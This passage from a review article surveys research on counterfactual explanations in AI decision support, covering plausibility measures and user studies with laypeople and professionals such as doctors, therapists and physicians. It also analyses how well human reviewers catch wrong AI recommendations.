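To the researchers' surprise, replacing the heart muscle alone never changed the prediction in 3,318 attempts, although thickened muscle is one of the first things clinicians look for in severe high blood pressure. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because the parts of the heart depend on each other. A weak model could also explain it. The model's AUROC was 0.65, which means it scored a random patient with high blood pressure above a random patient without it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

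The cardiologist said that "human oversight is needed" in deciding which organs the method suits, a decision an expert can make once, before release. His comments on the double wall are better evidence for checking individual counterfactuals, but two experts and a handful of images are too few to show how often such a check is necessary. The study concerns the plausibility of images that no one would apply to a patient, so it doesn't test whether advice works.

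### Measuring plausibility without an expert

One alternative to asking an expert is to check whether similar changes have happened before. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, compare a recommended change with changes recorded in the same people over time:

L = min over I of (1/s) Σ ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖

Here x is the actual case, e is the counterfactual, and Dᵢ is a change that person i went through. The software finds the set I of the s past changes most similar to the recommended one and averages their distances from it. Differences count for more in a feature that rarely changes.

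One study tested the counterfactual generator DiCE on a model that predicts acute respiratory failure. It used hospital records with measurements taken at admission and four hours later, and DiCE generated ten counterfactuals per patient. When DiCE could change any feature, about half of the counterfactuals altered a feature such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. In 74 per cent, at least one feature changed that had never changed in the records used for comparison. Not all of these counterfactuals are necessarily impossible, because some features take longer than four hours to change.

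When the researchers allowed only vital signs to change, every counterfactual was plausible by their measure, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients. To bring a patient's breathing rate to a recommended value, a doctor still has to find a treatment that changes it.

Asemota and Hooker also used past changes to guide the search, on census data with simulated career histories. An ordinary search had suggested that a 33-year-old Black woman become white and a "husband" to earn more than $50,000. Of the ordinary counterfactuals for that income, 84 per cent changed something immutable. With the guided search, none did, partly because the simulated histories never included such changes. The share of counterfactuals that achieved the wanted prediction fell from 93 to 53 per cent.

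The measure accounts for how much each feature changes but not where it starts. Suppose operators have often lowered the milling machine's speed from 1,450 to 1,400 rpm. Lowering it from 1,400 to 1,350 rpm then counts as just as familiar, even though it crosses the heat limit at 1,380. The researchers suggest that future work include the starting point.

Ratings by laypeople are cheaper than expert review but harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked 135 people to compare Wachter and colleagues' original method with CARE, a newer generator that tries to keep related features consistent and lets users set limits. Of the participants, 113 preferred CARE.

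The study's design favoured CARE, though. Participants always saw it first, and it offered five suggestions while the older method offered one. The researchers had also given CARE a rule that age can't fall. The older method had no such rule and sometimes recommended that students become younger to pass a course. On income data, where it often recommended getting older, most differences between the two methods' ratings disappeared. Participants found that advice about as realistic as CARE's, perhaps because ageing requires no effort, but a person can follow it only by waiting.

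Automatic measures agree poorly with such ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including closeness to the training data and whether a second model made the same prediction. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably help. The study was large enough to detect strong correlations but could have missed modest ones, and raters often disagreed. The raters may also have been wrong, since most people don't know which combinations of smell and colour occur in real mushrooms.

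*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) presents a model that correctly predicted the user's preferred counterfactual in 84 per cent of cases. But people may prefer advice because it is easy, which doesn't make it more likely to work.

Blind tests have a similar weakness, because they check whether records look real, and real records include prescriptions that harmed patients. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), a licensed expert and several language models couldn't consistently tell 50 generated patient records from 50 real ones. The generated records were therefore plausible, but the test didn't establish that their prescriptions were safe.

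### Whether the rejected advice would have failed

No one in these studies applied the counterfactuals that people rejected, so we can't calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate from the results. Suppose an engineer rejects 30 of 100 settings. If 30 of the 100 would have failed on the machine, every rejection may be correct. If only five would have failed, the engineer has rejected at least 25 of the 95 good ones, a false rejection rate of at least 26 per cent. So experts may make the plant worse off even when their objections are sensible.

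Experiments that score professionals' decisions against known answers come closer to measuring these rates. It could also help if clinicians accepted or rejected GlyTwin's insulin recommendations and researchers then ran all of them, including the rejected ones, in the simulator that Arefeen and colleagues used.

Researchers would also learn more if they asked for specific objections. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) has clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability separately, which is more useful to a developer than a general statement of distrust. It recommends using several experts because their reasoning can vary.

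### Which objections can become rules

If an engineer or clinician can state an objection in advance, it can often become a rule in the generator. The table sorts the main objections in these studies. It also includes unsafe side effects, which came up less because nobody had to act on the advice.

| Reason for rejection | Example | What a rule can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
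| Impossible combination | Heart muscle changes but the cavity inside it doesn't | Make linked features change together | Spotting links that nobody wrote down |
| Wrong direction | A student must become younger | Forbid the change | Deciding on the rule once |
| Missing context | An outside influence on the pulp process; a patient's wishes | Use the information if someone records it | Noticing what nobody recorded |
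| Unsafe side effect | A new drug interacts with one the patient already takes | Exclude known interactions | Judging unusual cases and unknown risks |
| Doubtful cause | The advice changes a symptom | Exclude known symptoms | Designing a trial when the cause is unknown |

*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) calls for rules of this kind, such as keeping values physiologically plausible and preserving legitimate correlations between features. Simple limits are already easy to set. For example, *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) used DiCE with a permitted range for each blood marker. But separate ranges have the same weakness here as for the milling machine's speed and torque, and the paper describes clinical validation with such ranges as an open problem.

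Even a complete set of formal rules can produce a counterfactual that nobody should follow. The software in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) translates a clinical trial's entry criteria into logic and calculates the smallest change that would reverse a decision. For a trial that only admits people with stage IV cancer, a patient at an earlier stage would become eligible if the cancer progressed. This counterfactual is correct, and the progression is useful for a clinician to monitor, but recommending it would be absurd. A developer can add a rule to forbid the recommendation, but only after somebody has thought of the case.

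The objection that models lack context is the hardest to turn into a rule, and selective review may not help with it. If the model has no data showing that a patient has stopped eating breakfast, it can assign high confidence to an insulin dose that is now too high, so the system won't send that dose to a clinician. The patient may be the only one who knows about the change, so they need a way to report it before the pump delivers the dose.

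## Experiments with people who receive counterfactuals without expert help

When a system sends a counterfactual straight to a patient or a loan applicant, only the recipient can reject a bad recommendation. They may know something missing from the model's data, such as a skipped breakfast, but they have to realise it matters and find a better action. Researchers have tested how well people do this, though only with invented cases where a mistake harmed nobody.

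### When the advice conflicts with the recipient's circumstances

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos studied rejected internship applications. Participants from the online platform Prolific played career counsellors helping students to reapply. They saw a student's skills in four subjects, rated from zero to five stars, and an explanation of the rejection. They then chose up to four courses, each of which added one star, from a three-semester timetable.

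The students were struggling to pay their rent, so the plan had to succeed and be quick. A successful plan earned the participant 10 cents if it took one semester, 5 cents if it took two and 1 cent if it took three. The model that decided on applications had no information about the timetable or the rent. In some tasks, the courses in the explanation fitted into two semesters. In others, they took three, although different courses would have worked in two.

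The researchers compared four kinds of explanation:

- One counterfactual, which listed star ratings that would have got the student the internship.
- Reason codes, which ranked the three most important subjects. Lenders already use similar lists to explain credit scores.
- Feature attributions, which showed the weight of each subject as a bar, without numbers.
- Two counterfactuals side by side.

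Each of the three experiments compared reason codes with one of the other formats, and every participant used both. The analyses covered 100, 100 and 102 people. The semester averages below include only successful plans, which all took two or three semesters.

| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters if the advice fits the timetable | Semesters if one of two counterfactuals fits | Semesters if the advice doesn't fit |
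|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, participants succeeded about equally often with the two formats. But when the advice didn't fit the timetable, only about 10 per cent of the successful plans based on a counterfactual took the two-semester route, compared with about 53 per cent of those based on reason codes. The effect size r, which is the test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size, was 0.61. Researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. When the advice did fit, participants were slightly faster with counterfactuals (r = 0.38).

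Feature attributions were no better than reason codes, and participants were slightly slower with them when the advice didn't fit (r = 0.27). Some participants saw that one subject had a much longer bar and insisted on taking that subject, even if it meant waiting for the third semester.

Showing participants two counterfactuals raised the success rate considerably (r = 0.51). Most participants found the one that fitted the timetable if there was one, but when neither fitted, nearly everyone followed one of them anyway, and the disadvantage compared with reason codes was the largest in the study (r = 0.75). A diverse set from a generator such as DiCE should therefore help Alice, the mortgage applicant, if one of the options suits her, but it may not help her find an option outside the set.

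Upadhyay and colleagues consider the conflicting timetable the more realistic case, because no model can record everything that matters to an applicant. A parent whose counterfactual is to earn $10,000 more may be unable to take extra shifts, but could use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. The counterfactual doesn't show that this would help. The researchers therefore want developers to look beyond counterfactuals, to show several if they use them, and to test every format on tasks where circumstances unknown to the model affect the best choice. They also suggest more work on ways for people to challenge the decision itself.

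How much this matters depends on how often advice conflicts with people's lives, which can't be estimated from the study because the researchers built the conflicts into the timetable. In the first experiment, a counterfactual saved 0.08 semesters compared with reason codes when it fitted and added 0.43 when it didn't. Reason codes would therefore be faster on average if more than about 16 per cent of the advice conflicted with something not included in the model.

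Upadhyay and colleagues interpret the slow plans as over-reliance, but the counterfactuals weren't wrong, since anyone who copied one got the student an internship, only later than necessary. Copying was also the safe choice, because a single counterfactual contains little information about what else would work. Still, a participant interested only in the bonus should have tried a two-semester plan if it had more than a one-in-five chance of working, because it paid five times as much.

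Some participants tried to save time by following part of the counterfactual and adding other courses. That may explain why about a fifth of the plans failed even though copying the counterfactual would always have succeeded. Formal guarantees for recourse depend on people carrying out the advice, but many participants who had a good reason to change it couldn't tell which changes would still work.

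Reason codes also had an advantage they wouldn't have everywhere, because the model was a simple weighted sum in which another star always helped, so the ranking was correct for every student. On the milling machine, the list "torque, then speed" could lead an operator to lower the speed below the heat limit. Reason codes also don't give a target value, which matters less for choosing courses than for setting an insulin dose.

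The participants were much like a debt adviser who knows Alice's circumstances but can't query the bank's model. So an expert reviewer, too, may have the missing information and still approve the recommendation because they can't test an alternative. The bank could let Alice or her adviser test plans on the model, but banks worry that applicants would use this access to game it.

### A chatbot that adapts the advice

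A language model could make it easier to ask for a different recommendation. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot around a model that predicts the risk of heart disease. The chatbot used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which could run the prediction model and call DiCE to search for changes in factors a patient can influence. If a user said a suggestion was impractical, the chatbot could offer another.

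Their design guidelines add several checks. Software screens each message for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate the chatbot. Fixed rules remove perverse suggestions, such as less exercise for an overweight young patient. A language model then checks whether the remaining advice is feasible, which is meant to prevent recommendations like intensive running for an 80-year-old with a heart condition.

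The researchers tested the chatbot with 34 adults, mostly from online heart disease groups and a Pilates studio in Leuven, who pretended to be patients from the dataset. Twenty-eight correctly identified the reason for a predicted risk, 32 found a way to lower it, and 30 worked out what a particular change would do. Each task took two or three minutes.

The 20 participants who had used conversational AI before scored about 19 per cent higher than the 14 novices. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65 per cent of them used the charts to check the advice, compared with 29 per cent of novices. Novices often just thanked the chatbot, and they seem to have questioned it less even though they had more need to. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect over-reliance but didn't measure it, and none of the tasks tested whether participants would reject bad advice.

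The researchers found no invented or harmful answers in the conversations, but with only 34 users, the true share of conversations with such an answer could still be as high as about 8 per cent. Advice can also be misleading even when the language model invents nothing. One participant discussed how to improve their walking to lower their risk of heart disease. Difficulty walking can be a symptom of heart disease, so this advice may have the same fault as moving the vibration sensor on the milling machine. A fluent explanation of why walking matters would make the fault harder for a patient to notice.

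The prediction model was 91.4 per cent accurate, but as with the milling data, a program that labelled everyone healthy might be about as accurate. The experiment also had no comparison group that received ordinary counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot added.

### Ranges, single values and reliance on the AI

Another option is to give people a range of values that would work. For the milling machine, this might be 1,395 to 1,405 rpm and 58 to 60 Nm. A range shows the operator how much accuracy is needed, whereas a single recommendation of 1,400 rpm and 61 Nm doesn't show that 62 Nm would fail. But giving a range doesn't correct the error if the model has learned the wrong heat limit.

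Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ranges with single-point counterfactuals for an AI's estimates of house prices. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person received the estimates with either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single-point counterfactual or ranges. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI's estimate to be €50,000 lower.

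Participants first guessed the true prices of 20 houses with the AI's estimates in front of them. Three of the groups also saw explanations. Only the group shown ranges guessed significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. The difference for single-point counterfactuals fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). The three explanation formats didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better than single points, although Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other explanations.

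For the next 20 houses, participants guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate before seeing the estimate or an explanation. No format made either guess more accurate. Participants may therefore have used the explanations to adjust individual estimates without learning how the model worked. That would be a problem for a machine operator, who needs some idea of how the model behaves to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

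In the last part, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or their own estimate for each of 30 houses. People who had received ranges chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all ten features of the house. When the researchers hid three features, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanation format made no difference.

Relying more on the AI probably helped participants here, since they tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed it. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether ranges would also make people rely more on an inaccurate model. An explanation that increases trust regardless of the advice's quality makes people accept more bad advice as well as good.

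For example, suppose a patient rejects 30 per cent of bad insulin recommendations and 20 per cent of good ones, and a persuasive explanation halves both figures. With the invented costs used earlier (a loss of 1,000 from a bad recommendation and a gain of 50 from a good one), the explanation changes the average value of a recommendation by

(1 − r) × 0.10 × 50 − r × 0.15 × 1,000 = 5 − 155r

The patient benefits on average only if the failure rate r is below about 3.2 per cent. At 10 per cent, GlyTwin's rate in the physiological simulator, the patient would be 10.5 worse off per recommendation. A measure of reliance alone can't show whether an explanation makes people reject a larger share of the bad advice than of the good, which is what matters.

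### Recognising a wrong prediction

One experiment deliberately included wrong predictions. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, studied predictive process monitoring, which uses records of business processes to predict how a current case will end. Their 179 participants were master's students in business and IT, doctoral researchers who analyse such records, and workers from Prolific. About 60 per cent had no experience of this kind of analysis, and the researchers didn't specifically recruit loan officers.

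Each participant decided on four loan applications, first with only the AI's prediction and then with an explanation too. The explanation was a feature importance chart from LIME, an if-then rule or a counterfactual from DiCE. Two of the four predictions were wrong, so a participant who always agreed with the AI would get two decisions right. The researchers told some participants that the model was 96 per cent accurate and others that it was 63 per cent accurate. All of them saw the same model, which was actually 85 per cent accurate.

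| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct decisions out of 4, before | Correct decisions out of 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature importance | 2.14 | 2.21 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| 63% | Feature importance | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 |

Counterfactuals were the only format with a significant improvement, mainly among participants who believed the model was 63 per cent accurate (p = 0.002). Chae and colleagues think people examine an explanation more closely when they doubt the model. That fits with a stroke-rehabilitation experiment in which laypeople accepted fewer wrong AI assessments with counterfactuals than with feature-based explanations.

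In terms of the catch rate k and the false rejection rate q from the earlier calculation, the average score is 2k + 2(1 − q), which gives

k − q = (score − 2) / 2

For counterfactuals with the low stated accuracy, this value is 0.42, above the 0.21 a reviewer must exceed to be worth using under the invented costs. With the high stated accuracy, it is −0.08, so these participants did slightly worse than if they had agreed with every prediction. A company that advertises its model's accuracy may therefore weaken the only check on the model's advice.

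However, the figures for the most successful group contradict each other. After the explanation, its members reportedly made 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the AI 3.48 times on average. For both figures to be true, they would have had to agree with an average of 2.16 correct predictions, but there were only two. At least one figure must be wrong, which makes the study's strongest result uncertain.

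The design also leaves unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. No group made a second decision without seeing an explanation, so reconsidering the case may have helped by itself. Everyone judged the same four cases, so one obvious error among them could have strongly affected the results. Half of the predictions were wrong, whereas in practice a patient or operator may go weeks without seeing an error and stop looking for one.

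### Felt and measured understanding

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In each of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes. They liked the counterfactuals' explicit numbers, which made choosing courses easier. Yet when the advice didn't fit the timetable, the formats they preferred led to slower plans. The researchers suspect that people disliked reason codes because using them takes more thought.

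The loan experiment found the opposite mismatch. Participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals, which produced the largest measured improvement in their decisions, and most satisfied with rules, which produced no significant improvement. So developers can't correct for the mismatch by assuming that popular explanations are always worse.

An older experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), measured a difference between two kinds of counterfactuals, though participants didn't seem to notice it. In a game called Alien Zoo, 100 people chose plants to feed a group of aliens, which grew or shrank depending on its diet. Growth depended on one plant, but only if the amounts of two others met certain conditions. After every two feedings, players saw counterfactuals for their choices. One version of the game used the nearest counterfactual,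 and the other used only combinations from the training data, which the researchers treated as plausible.

Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but players learned more from the nearest ones. In the survey afterwards, the two groups rated their experience about the same. The researchers suggest that a small change to a player's own choice seems more natural than a typical example from the data. A small change may also make it easier to see which plant made the difference.

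Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, with credit models, advice that resembles real cases is more likely to work on another model, but the Alien Zoo results suggest that people may learn less from it. For an insulin dose, developers should put safety ahead of learning. But the game used abstract plants so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results, and a patient with years of diabetes experience might find a typical case easier to learn from.

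Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which state what caused a decision. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same task and found that people made better decisions themselves with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Understanding the AI and deciding well are therefore separate outcomes. Röber and colleagues' review of earlier studies found a similar split. People consistently said counterfactuals were useful, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results.

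Trust can be equally misleading. In the heart disease study, novices rated their understanding somewhat lower than experienced users did but trusted the chatbot about as much, although neither difference was statistically significant. One participant trusted it because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". That is reassuring only if the participant would have noticed a mistake. A satisfaction survey can't measure whether users notice mistakes, but a clinic could test this by showing them recommendations known to be bad, as a plant can do with its engineers.

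### Which outcomes the experiments measured

| Study | Task success | Understanding of the model | Opinion of the explanation | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Successful plans; semesters needed | Not tested | Preferred format | Inferred from course choices |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Correct answers about predicted risk | Self-rated | Trust, usefulness of advice, workload | Inferred from questions and use of charts |
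| Röber and colleagues | Error in estimated house prices | Guessing the AI's estimate | Not used | Choosing the AI over oneself |
| Chae and colleagues | Correct loan decisions | Not tested | Satisfaction, simplicity; confidence in decisions | Agreement with the AI |
| Kuhl and colleagues | Growth of the alien group | Naming the plants that mattered | Survey of usefulness and clarity | Not measured |

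None of these experiments measured harm or long-term results. The students who waited a third semester for housing were fictional, and no participant took a drug or changed a machine setting. Most sessions lasted under an hour, too short to show whether people get better at spotting bad advice with practice or stop checking once they are used to the system. The errors in the loan experiment were in predictions rather than recommended settings, and none of the studies measured what share of harmful counterfactuals a layperson would refuse to follow.

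## Experiments with professionals who check AI recommendations

Laypeople in the experiments above were often poor at telling bad advice from good. A doctor or an engineer should do better, but researchers have rarely measured by how much. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how often people accept wrong AI advice or reject correct advice. Twenty used novices, and only two people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

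In these experiments, professionals diagnosed patients, assessed movements and chose treatments. Nobody applied the results to a real patient, and none of the professionals had to approve a setting from a counterfactual generator. The rates below are therefore only a rough guide to what a process engineer would catch.

### How often doctors stop a wrong diagnosis

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked each doctor to diagnose 30 synthetic patients from their age, gender and symptoms. The doctor first picked one of four diagnoses, then saw the AI's choice and stated confidence, and could change the answer. After each case, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 71 per cent of the time, while the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time without it.

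When doctors disagreed with the AI, whether they accepted its diagnosis depended heavily on how much they trusted it. Doctors with high trust switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8 per cent for doctors with less trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent for the other doctors.

These percentages leave out the cases where doctor and AI agreed from the start, so they aren't yet a catch rate k and a false rejection rate q. But the missing cases can be estimated. The doctors' own first answers were wrong 26 per cent of the time, and the simulated AI picked its wrong answers at random from three options. Both should therefore have picked the same wrong diagnosis in about 8.7 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, which leaves 91.3 per cent in which they disagreed. If the doctors'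 own accuracy didn't vary with their trust, this gives

k ≈ 0.913 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.68 with high trust, and 0.913 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.84 with lower trust

q ≈ 0.26 × 0.68 ≈ 0.18 with low trust, and 0.26 × 0.40 ≈ 0.10 otherwise

A reviewer with these rates would be well worth using under the invented costs from earlier, but the experiment made the doctors' task easier than most real reviews. The researchers drew the AI's errors at random, so many fell on easy patients, whereas a real model tends to fail on unusual cases that a doctor may also get wrong. The AI was wrong in 29 per cent of cases and the doctors found out each time, so they had more reason to stay alert than an engineer who rarely sees a bad setting.

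The doctors could also work out a diagnosis themselves from the symptoms, whereas an engineer who doesn't know the heat limit can't work out the figure of 1,350 rpm.

### Therapists who saw counterfactuals

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew tested counterfactuals from DiCE on seven therapists, who had nearly 13 years of experience on average, and ten students with no experience in stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored how far each survivor could move and whether the survivor compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning the trunk.

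Participants first scored a video on their own. They then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and could revise their own score. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features that most influenced the network's score ("salient features"). The other condition added counterfactuals in words to the same chart. One counterfactual showed how much lower two measures of shoulder and elbow movement would have to be for the score to drop from full to limited range of motion.

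Each participant judged eight cases per condition. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the network was right in three and wrong in five. The F1 scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Change in F1 score after seeing wrong outputs, features only | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Change in F1 score after seeing wrong outputs, with counterfactuals | −2.8 | −14.0 |
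| Additional wrong outputs rejected with counterfactuals | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
| Additional right outputs rejected with counterfactuals | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |
| Time per decision, features only | 49 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Time per decision, with counterfactuals | 70 seconds | 80 seconds |

Wrong AI outputs made both therapists and laypeople less accurate than they had been on their own, even when they saw counterfactuals. The therapists lost less accuracy than the laypeople, so expertise gave them some protection.

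Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent compared with salient features. That figure is the net gain in right decisions over all cases (29 out of 136), so it combines changes in how often reviewers caught wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones. For the therapists, counterfactuals raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points but also raised the false rejection rate by 29. The therapists therefore mostly became more suspicious of all outputs, and hardly better at telling right ones from wrong ones. With the invented costs used earlier, this change is worthwhile only if more than about 4.3 per cent of recommendations are bad, before counting the extra time.

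The laypeople seem to have gained more, since their catch rate rose by 56 points and their false rejection rate by 13. But these counts are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. If counterfactuals helped laypeople reject that many more wrong outputs, the loss of accuracy should have shrunk by far more than four points. The two measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that participants were already doing better in the counterfactual condition before they saw any AI output, perhaps because the videos were easier to judge. In that case, the counterfactuals helped less than the counts suggest.

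Participants rated their trust at about 74 out of 100 with salient features and 45 with counterfactuals. Since the network was right in only 37.5 per cent of the selected cases, Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactuals may help people estimate a model's accuracy. But the network did much better in ordinary tests, with F1 scores of about 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation, so a therapist whose trust stayed at 45 would be too sceptical when it performed at that level. Some therapists complained that the counterfactuals were harder to read, and this alone may have lowered trust.

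The false rejection rate comes from only seven therapists judging three right outputs each, so one unusually sceptical therapist could shift it considerably. The study defined "right" as agreeing with the scores of a single expert therapist.

More importantly, the therapists were only assessing movements. The counterfactuals described how a movement would have to differ to get another score, and nobody was supposed to act on them. The therapists could also check the AI's score against the video. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have caught a bad treatment recommendation, for which the evidence appears only after the patient has followed it.

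### Physicians who chose cancer treatments

A closer parallel to choosing a machine setting comes from Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They had 32 physicians choose between two treatments, called "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, the physicians chose three times:

- after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, in which red always improved survival
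- after also seeing a simulated model's predictions for this particular patient
- after also learning how well the model had performed in tests and whether its training data included similar patients.

Many physicians changed their minds as soon as they saw the model's predictions, before they had any information about the model's quality. For one patient who met the trial's entry criteria, the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to the blue one. When the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 switched.

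That information often had little effect on the physicians' choices when it came. One patient was unlike anyone in the trial or the model's training data. For this patient, 23 physicians switched to blue after seeing the model's predictions. Only three changed their choice again when they learned that the training data contained nobody similar, although the physicians' confidence fell. Nine changed their choice at this stage for another patient who was missing from the training data.

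Hussain and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. They also found that physicians were largely unable to describe the validation procedures they had just read about, although knowing about those procedures had made the model seem more reliable.

But the experiment had no correct treatment, so it can't show how often physicians catch wrong recommendations, and some of the switches were reasonable. If a model trained on similar patients predicts that this patient won't benefit from the red treatment, a physician has a reason to choose the blue one. And a physician who distrusted the model for the patient outside its training data had only a trial to rely on, which had also excluded such patients. The physicians were also inexperienced for a test of expert review. Half were residents in internal medicine, and only three were fully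 trained cancer or blood specialists.

Even so, a warning shown after the recommendation seems to be a weak safeguard. If software can detect that a setting lies outside the training data, it would be safer to withhold the setting until an engineer has worked out their own than to display it with a caution underneath.

### Which explanations influence clinicians

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The explanations were counterfactuals, attributions (which resemble the salient features above), and rules listing conditions that were enough to put a patient in the highest-risk group.

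Thirty-nine nurses and physicians ranked the five measurements they considered most important for each of five synthetic patients. They then saw the explanations one at a time and could revise their rankings. They also rated each type of explanation on scales from −2 to +2.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of ranking changes | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
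| Self-reported influence | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Self-reported increase in trust, per case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Attribution had the most influence by both measures, and Brown and colleagues recommend it as the main type of explanation in clinical systems. Clinicians also disliked the counterfactuals, and 15 of their 23 written comments about them were negative.

The ranking changes may be partly due to the number of measurements displayed. The attribution charts showed an average of 5.6 measurements (the five strongest plus any that appeared in the other two explanations), while the counterfactuals showed an average of 3.8. Seeing more measurements gave clinicians more opportunities to revise a ranking.

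The study also did not test whether greater influence led to better decisions. The researchers chose all five patients because the model rated them as high risk, and an expert checked that the cases looked realistic and high-risk. The clinicians therefore had no false alarms to catch, and nobody scored their rankings as right or wrong. Brown and colleagues caution that explanations can lead to poorer decisions when the model's prediction is incorrect, citing a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) on diagnosing hospital patients and a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) on choosing antidepressants.

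In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors with high trust accepted more wrong diagnoses, so a clinic that chooses explanations by how much they increase trust could catch a smaller share of them.

### When a human and an AI do better together

Ideally, an expert reviewing an AI's answers is more accurate than either would be alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that human–AI teams often fail to achieve this. Their experiments used laypeople and puzzles, but the results show why it is difficult.

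Let a be the AI's accuracy, α the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, and ρ the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with the correct one. The combined accuracy is

aα + (1 − a)ρ

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)ρ > a(1 − α)

The person must correct more errors than they introduce. This is harder than catching errors, because the person also has to find the right answer.

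Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, selected so that the AI was right on 60 per cent of them. People who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the correct ones and fixed 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 48.5 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent they would have scored by agreeing with the AI every time.

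Another group also saw an explanation written by the AI. They accepted 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and fixed 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, which was higher than the AI's. It is unknown whether they also did better than people working alone, because every group had the AI's answers.

Even this successful group would have lowered the accuracy of a better AI. People who accept 89.2 per cent of correct answers and fix 47.5 per cent of wrong ones improve on the AI only if its accuracy is below about 81 per cent. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, their final answers would be right about 88 per cent of the time. This comparison counts every error equally, unlike the earlier cost calculation.

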